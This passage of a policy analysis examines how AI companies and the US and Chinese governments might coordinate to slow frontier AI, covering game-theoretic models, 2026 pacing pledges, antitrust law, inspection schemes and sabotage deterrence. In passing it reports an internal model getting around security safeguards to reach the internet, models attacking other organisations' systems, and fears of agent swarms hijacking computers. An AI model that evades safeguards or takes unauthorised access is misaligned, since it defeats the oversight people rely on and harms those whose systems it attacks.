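A modest safety advance, from 21% to 16%, therefore makes a disaster about four times as likely. Further advances make a disaster less likely, because the states are already taking the gamble. Very hostile states are more likely to be taking it from the start, so safety research is more likely to help them than to help friendlier rivals. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer.

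Shared safety research also can't replace slowing down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability and draws people and computing power away from safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, roughly estimates the difference in a scenario with three companies and a 75% risk of catastrophe. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the risk to 54%, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4%. These figures depend on assumptions about the danger and are not forecasts.

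Gan also concludes that openness would slow companies down, which seems to contradict Bostrom's conclusion. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each company's research would also advance everyone's technology, so the company would bear all the danger its research added. In the model, companies then slow to the pace they would have chosen together, taking 69 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

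Bostrom's argument concerns openness that narrows the gap between rivals but still lets one of them win, while Gan's requires openness so complete that nobody can win. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Complete openness would also be hard to maintain, because a company that hid one important discovery would have a lead over everyone who had kept the agreement.

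## Can companies agree to slow down without their governments?

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several American AI companies supported slowing down, and two of the companies delayed some of their work. No law required this, and US competition law may forbid the companies from agreeing to slow down. In 2019, Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make such cooperation more likely, and these factors are useful for judging how far the companies got.

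### The five factors

The factors are the ones Jervis listed for states, with new names: high trust; shared upside (a high payoff from mutual restraint, C); low exposure (a small loss from holding back alone, so a high S); low advantage (a small gain from racing alone, so a low T); and shared downside (a bad result when everyone races, so a low R).

Suppose a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. It should hold back too if pC + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)R. When C is greater than T, and R is greater than S, this means that p must exceed (R − S)/((R − S) + (C − T)). Trust is the confidence a company has, and the other four factors lower the confidence it needs. In the assurance game with C=4, T=3, R=2 and S=1, improving each factor by half a point has these effects:

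| Change | Factor | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50% |
| C rises to 4.5 | Shared upside | 40% |
| T falls to 2.5 | Low advantage | 40% |
| S rises to 1.5 | Low exposure | 33% |
| R falls to 1.5 | Shared downside | 33% |

In the prisoner's dilemma no amount of trust is enough, so something has to change the payoffs first.

Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a company that cheats needs only a small gain to take the lead. Disagreement about the danger also makes it harder, because cautious companies have less reason to trust a rival that thinks the risk is small. Trust can also grow or collapse as companies react to each other, since a company that visibly trusts its rivals less gives them a reason to trust it less.

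Customers, courts and regulators can change companies' incentives. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it gains less by cutting safety to get ahead. But it can't pay more than it has. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage would pay for at most a tenth of it, so lawsuits are least effective at preventing the worst disasters.

### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,171 signatures by 29 July. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Because competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, the signatories wanted the world to have the option of slowing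 down, though they didn't ask anyone to do so yet.

Companies in an assurance game need to know that the others would also prefer restraint. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing these before the government got involved. But people give up little by signing, and most employees don't decide how fast their company trains its models.

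Amodei does make such decisions, and on 12 September 2026 he published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, without halting training. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. Second, after the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

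Amodei thinks that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show how AI goes wrong, so he believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

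- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives an outside team, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and helps to assess training methods as well as finished models. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way.
- **Coordination in democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
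- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The embedded evaluators were the only part of the plan that anyone committed to, and Anthropic made that commitment voluntarily and for itself alone. Evaluators could raise trust between rivals by making their promises more believable, but they need specific promises to check. In September Anthropic promised evaluators access but did not commit to any particular pace of development.

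### What the companies did next

The other chief executives responded quickly. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports favourable responses from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI), and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports one from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

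On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It leaves the companies to police themselves, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

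On the same day, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, months before its models started attacking other organisations' systems. A rival deciding whether to trust OpenAI's signature would have had to take that report into account.

In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It was responding to a failure in its own systems, and a company with no rivals could make the same decision.

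Anthropic's largest steps came on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists them:

- Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It said that no incident had caused this.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its tools for detecting misuse.
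- It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.
- After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve future ones.

The waiting period is a promise that embedded evaluators can check, but it is short. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a developer trained four such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of this research for 56 days a year. A 90-day wait would keep it out for 360 days, so each model could start to help only when its successor was almost ready. Researchers could still use older models during the wait, so even 90 days would slow recursive self-improvement without preventing it.

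Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, proposing shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A day earlier, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Hassabis had supported pacing in September, but his company was benefiting from the process that Amodei most wanted to slow down.

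Amodei believes that companies can also influence each other without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this is right, careful companies attract better staff, so they lose less by acting alone.

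Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example therefore encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low. Hiring is probably better at spreading practices that are easy to adopt than at spreading delays, because a recruit who admires a slower company may still take a job at a faster one.

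### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of the reason. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement between AI companies to release weaker models or delay releases resembles a limit on output, because customers get less than they would if the companies competed.

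Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, even though the association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The law may also apply to agreements about things other than prices and quantities. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case. The carmakers' alleged agreement delayed a safety improvement, whereas AI companies would be delaying something they consider dangerous, but both are agreements between competitors to develop technology more slowly.

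The law still allows each company to slow down by itself, even because it expects others to follow, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. But rivals in an assurance game need to tell each other that they will hold back if the others do, and a court may treat such statements as evidence of an agreement.

Four consumers made this argument on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, when they filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. They want triple damages, a court order to stop the conduct and a jury trial.

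Stan explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. On this account, the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and the plaintiffs use this to argue that the companies knew the legal risk. They cite Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption to argue that the companies went ahead anyway. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake.

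The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed, and publicly supporting a slower pace is very different from agreeing on a speed, date or limit. Lehane's statement about several weeks of joint work is probably their best evidence, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on speed. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed customers, which will be difficult if AI was advancing as quickly as Amodei says.

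The case was still at an early stage in late 2026. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the court had not certified a class by 3 October, so the four consumers could not yet represent other subscribers. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails, because lawyers will advise executives to say less to each other.

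*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would face the same difficulty. Under it, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, and other developers would pause related work when they heard of it. They would all resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. A company that stops work on its own dangerous model takes little legal risk. The risk comes from competitors agreeing in advance to stop as well, but that agreement is what would keep the cautious company from falling behind.

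### Whom would an exemption protect?

The Trump administration was hostile to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for an exemption while also lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Amodei had described a much narrower waiver for safety conversations.

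The case against an exemption from competition law starts with who would benefit. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down. Karpf accepts that competition can make AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. Trent is harsher, writing that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat". Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which helps the critics' case because competition law exists largely to stop companies from protecting their commercial advantages together.

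The case for an exemption is that competition here may harm people who are not customers. Askell and colleagues observe that a price war traps companies but benefits the public, so the law should stop companies from agreeing to end it. A race to cut safety traps companies in a similar way, but it also leaves the public worse off. Applying the law against collusion would then preserve competition that endangers the people the law is meant to protect.

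The "moat" objection, that rules protect large companies from smaller rivals, applies better to some rules than to others. If audits and evaluators cost the same for every company, small companies will find them harder to afford. A speed limit on the most advanced models, by contrast, gives followers time to catch up. The leaders could still gain from a limit they set themselves, since they would spend less on training and worry less about each other. An antitrust exemption would therefore be much easier to defend if a public body set and monitored the pace than if the companies settled it privately.

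Companies may not need an exemption for much of the work. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. American law has long offered several possibilities:

- Companies can lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because courts protect joint petitions to the government.
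- They can register a joint research venture under a 1984 law, which limits the damages they might owe. This suits shared safety research, but the protection doesn't generally cover agreements that restrict members' other research.
- They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. A favourable answer doesn't prevent private suits like *Buist*.
- The government can sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. It did this for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

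These routes are enough for shared tests, incident reports and safety research. It is much harder for companies to use them to set a binding limit on the pace of development unless the government takes part.

### What was missing, and what needed a state

Shared downside was the factor most clearly present. More than a thousand employees had warned that AI might advance beyond human control, and the heads of the leading companies had at least endorsed a slower pace. There was also a shared upside, provided that companies used the extra time well. If Amodei is right that a year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the danger, every company would benefit.

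It is less clear how much a company risked by slowing down alone. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks was also most of the gap between Moonshot and the best closed models when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yet Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little or that it would make the company safer, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The risk also grows with the length of the delay, which helps explain why the companies' voluntary steps were small.

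Trust among the companies was weak. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the accord encourages other companies to use outside evaluators too. But the companies had no shared limit on the pace of AI development for evaluators to check.

The factor most clearly missing was a low advantage for companies that kept racing. Such a company would gain on Anthropic while Anthropic delayed, without penalty. If improvements in AI speed up the next improvements, even a short lead could grow.

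A government can change companies' incentives in a way that they can't, by fining any company that races. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with T=4, C=3, R=2 and S=1, a fine worth more than 1 point makes holding back the better choice whatever a company's rivals do. The companies would no longer need to trust each other, only to believe that the government would catch and fine anyone who raced. Companies could write penalties into a private contract, but a court might refuse to enforce a contract that restrains trade, and a company could decline to sign.

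Other industries have regulated themselves with some success, but the threat of state action seems to help. Askell and colleagues compare two American programmes. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among operators, and most observers consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One likely reason is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions.

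In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. States could generally require more, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees that the law should preserve liability and that liability alone isn't enough, because companies' incentives don't match the public's.

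An American law would still leave out foreign rivals. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress. The less they depend on it, the more an American company or the US government would risk by slowing down without an agreement with China.

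## What stops rival governments from agreeing, and what have they agreed?

The United States and China could not simply promise each other to slow down, because each would want proof that the other had. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman asked why states keep paying for arms races when a deal could spare them the expense. They argued that this need for proof is the main obstacle to arms control in general.

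### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors must see enough to convince a rival that a state is keeping its promise, but what they see may also help the rival attack the state or copy its work. Coe and Vaynman argue that this usually prevents a deal, because the least inspection that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow. A state may therefore keep inspectors out even when it is not cheating.

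One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors searched the country for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and American intelligence used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security forces. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those security forces' buildings. Iraq had got rid of nearly all its banned weapons by then, but it was never open enough to prove it. The United States invaded in 2003, partly because it believed the weapons still existed.

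The trade-off is easier to see with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a deal is worth 10 more to each state than racing. A cheat loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Intrusive inspections that caught every cheat would cost a state 30 in lost secrets, and inspections that caught half would cost 15. Discreet inspections cost half as much for the same chance of catching a cheat. A deal is possible only if the lost secrets cost less than 10:

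| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of being caught that deters cheating | Cost of intrusive inspections | Cost of discreet inspections | Which inspections allow a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 7.5 | 3.8 | Either |
| 40 | 50% | 15 | 7.5 | Only discreet ones |
| 100 | 75% | 22.5 | 11.3 | Neither |

A state that secretly built superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage, so AI probably belongs near the bottom of the table. A deal would then need inspections that reveal even less about the inspected state, or a way to reduce what a state could gain by cheating.

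Better instruments made agreement easier during the Cold War. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal that each country let the other photograph it from the air, because it regarded the flights as spying. Within a decade, satellites could photograph missile silos without anyone's permission. Satellites could count launchers but not warheads, and the first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, restricted the number of launchers and left out warheads.

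Arms control is harder for AI than for missiles. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that it is least likely for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian versions look alike. Inspectors then have to look at almost everything, so they learn far more than the deal requires.

### Data centres, chips and weights

How much an AI inspection would expose depends on what the inspectors examine. Satellites can already photograph large data centres, with their cooling equipment and power lines, so a treaty that relied on these pictures would reveal almost nothing new. The pictures show roughly how much computing a site can do, but not what it is computing. Inspectors inside the building would learn more, including how to disable the site.

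Counting chips reveals somewhat more. A frontier model needs many thousands of specialised chips, and Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. Sales records and serial numbers could therefore show roughly how much computing power each country has. Governments would consider that total sensitive, but it wouldn't help a rival build better models. As China makes more of its own chips, the count will become less reliable unless China lets inspectors into its factories.

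Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check how developers use their chips. Each chip would periodically record a fingerprint of the model it was training, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can recover the weights from the code. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the training runs the developer had declared.

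The sample can be small. If a country used 1% of its declared chips for a secret run, a random check of 300 declared chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one used in that run, whether the country had declared 100,000 chips or 10 million. But sampling can't find chips the country never declared. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the declared runs were genuine by repeating parts of them with the real weights and data. For this, they would need computers that both governments trusted and neither could steal from.

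Giving inspectors direct access to a model's weights exposes the most. Unlike a missile, a model can be copied during an inspection, since anyone who copies the weights has the model, and even a very large one fits on a few disks. Inspectors could instead test the model on the developer's own machines and report only whether it exceeded an agreed limit.

Satellite pictures, chip counts and fingerprints therefore reveal least, and they suit checks on a limit on very large training runs. They would be less useful for slowing recursive self-improvement, which worries Amodei most. AI agents running experiments on AI use chips much as agents working for paying customers do, so an inspector might have to read their work to tell the difference.

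### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other by threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state seeking dominance through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, because they would fear defeat if it succeeded and catastrophe if the state lost control of the AI. Since every state can foresee the sabotage, none has much reason to seek dominance this way. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

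The sabotage could begin with spies or hackers who quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear to each other and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The threat of sabotage has to be very reliable to work. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and a failed attempt at -50. It will hold back only if it expects to fail more than two-thirds of the time. If its rivals have an 80% chance of noticing the project in time, their sabotage must succeed at least 83% of the time. If that chance is only 60%, even perfect sabotage isn't enough.

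Critics doubt that rivals would notice in time. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence, in which an attack is obvious. An AI project could leap ahead through a better algorithm, with no change visible to satellites. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require perfect observation. This is reasonable because a frontier project employs many people whom a rival could recruit or hack. But if AI were improving itself quickly, spies would need to learn of a breakthrough within weeks.

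Escalation is a more serious problem because both countries have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would attack a programme that looked harmless, but they think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A defender of MAIM can answer that quiet sabotage need not lead to war, since none followed when the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2010. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the worm probably delayed its programme by no more than a year or two. A developer with copies of its model weights elsewhere might recover much faster.

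It is also unclear what would justify an attack. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis argues that deterrence needs a clearer and earlier red line than the obvious one, which is AI that improves itself without human help. Events in 2026 support this. Amodei and Google DeepMind both said publicly that AI was helping to build better AI, but the change was gradual, and nobody could say when it became intolerable. A vague threat can still make a rival cautious, as American threats over Taiwan have done, but it is more dangerous when a company can cross the line without its government noticing.

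Sabotage and inspection also work against each other. A government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres and to suspect inspectors of choosing targets. This would make every inspection in the earlier table more burdensome. Threats of sabotage might restrain two rivals for a while, but they would make it harder to agree on a treaty to replace them.

### Do both powers want to avoid a race?

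Governments would need less inspection if each believed that racing was against its own interests. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, because the other side may win, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of whatever the winner builds.

A war could start even if nobody intends to stop a rival's AI project. Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could both expect to win. One side might not know that a cyberattack had already crippled its weapons. Rendall and colleagues also worry that a weaker state might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, with the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

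They support their doubts that China is racing by quoting the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if their government fears China. In 2024 an American body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. This is good evidence that Americans have exaggerated, but weaker evidence about China's plans. China's best developer is only about three months behind, so China could start racing at short notice, whatever it intended before.

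Opponents argue that restraint would hand the lead to China. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead, partly for safety, because a country with "a healthy lead" could give up some of it to make its AI safe and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, Washington would care enough about safety to slow down, and nobody would use the technology to become a dictator at home.

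The size of the lead is another problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. If the United States is three months ahead, it can use at most three months for extra safety work before China catches up, but Amodei thinks a year or two is necessary. A three-month lead also supports Aschenbrenner's warning against slowing down alone, since a one-year American pause would put China ahead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. Neither country can get the extra year or two by itself unless its lead grows considerably.

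Rendall and colleagues make a strong case that both countries would be better off without a race, but that would not stop them from racing if neither trusted the other. They quote Hendrycks and his co-authors, who fear that officials could accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments had discussed AI before Trump returned to office. Fudan University traces the talks to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

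Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said the countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected tighter American controls on Chinese AI.

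Xi visited Washington in September, and both governments then published what they had agreed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the Chinese State Council's version alongside the American one. The two are almost the same, but the Chinese version uses "AI" instead of "SI", Trump's preferred term, and puts the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November. The exchange is probably called "next" because the two sides had already held talks on AI at trade consultations just before the summit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported.

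The texts leave out the details that would make the channel useful. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. A 1971 agreement was more specific, requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

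A communication channel between rival governments helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that reports a dangerous AI incident may also reveal how advanced its developers are, much as companies reveal their progress by issuing safety warnings in Ding's model.

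American officials made clear that they were not offering to slow AI development. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The same source quotes a speech on 10 November in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", but made no commitment to slow AI development.

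China's public position was warmer but no more specific. After the September summit, it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, and Trump offered more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence.

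The next day, Bessent described a more concrete result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He ranked this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). AI, he said, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted more fully in Faisal (2026), *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). The Chinese account includes Xi's general remark about human control but doesn't mention military AI. The understanding goes further than the nuclear promise of 2024 if it covers every major military action, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

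This promise would be very hard to check. A drone that waits for a human's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for approval overnight. Inspectors would have to read the code in a rival's weapons, and Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse that kind of access.

Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November, saying that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported the claim in *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting mentions only an action plan for the overall relationship.

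It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there, so Washington could count the summit as that exchange. But the Chinese account does not mention a session of the dialogue, and neither government appears to have announced a separate one by early December.

On the scale that runs from incident reports to a verified pause, the governments had got this far:

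| Step | What the two governments had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | Agreed to set up a channel, without publicly defining an incident |
| Shared safety findings | Planned to compare ways of testing models; published no results |
| Common standards | Trump announced joint safety rules; no text had appeared |
| Limits on pace | Nothing |
| Verified pause | Nothing |

The understanding on military AI limits how armed forces use AI but leaves developers free to make it as capable as they like, so it does not fit on this scale.

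None of these measures lets one country's inspectors into the other, which is what Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict. But a simpler explanation is that the Trump administration did not want limits on American AI. Neither government has publicly offered the other a limit that would need inspecting, so they have not yet had to decide how much inspection they could tolerate.

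## How long could a pause between two powers last?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop AI development at some limit and let inspectors check. Each would want to know how long it had to react if the other cheated. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, concludes that this reaction time shrinks as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats. In the main example, both countries would willingly keep a three-year pause when it begins, but not after about nineteen months.

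### How long a leader can stand still

Consider first a leader that stops alone. The follower keeps advancing in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up the leader's ideas from publications, leaks, theft and the output of the leader's models, which Gan calls diffusion. Let G be the gap in capability between them, a the follower's own progress each month, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. (This δ has nothing to do with the discount factor in the earlier games.)

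The gap then shrinks at a rate of a + δG a month. Diffusion slows down as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. To find when the gap reaches zero:

- Write the rate as δ(G + a/δ). The quantity G + a/δ therefore falls at a constant percentage rate, δ.
- If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, this quantity is (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) after t months.
- The follower catches up when G is zero, so when the quantity has fallen to a/δ. This takes T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

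Suppose the gap is 100 points, and the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13 from diffusion, so δ is 0.13. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader at 16.4 points a month, the leader's raw lead was about six months. But the follower needs about twelve months to catch up once the leader pauses, because it gains less from diffusion as the gap narrows. After six months it is still 32 points behind, and its speed has fallen to 7.5 points a month.

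The six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time are judgements by AI Futures, a forecasting group. It puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses these figures to estimate how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If catching up takes twelve months, the estimated share is 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for six months and 58% for eight. A fuller version of the model, in which more chips and better AI speed up research over time, gives 81% for the six-month lead.

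In Gan's scenario, the leader can pause alone for up to twelve months before the follower overtakes it, but a joint pause can last longer. A full-speed race to AI that surpasses human scientists carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for twelve months and uses the time for safety research, the risk falls to 29%. A joint pause lowers it to 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. These figures assume that the first country to finish also makes the other's AI safe, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79%.

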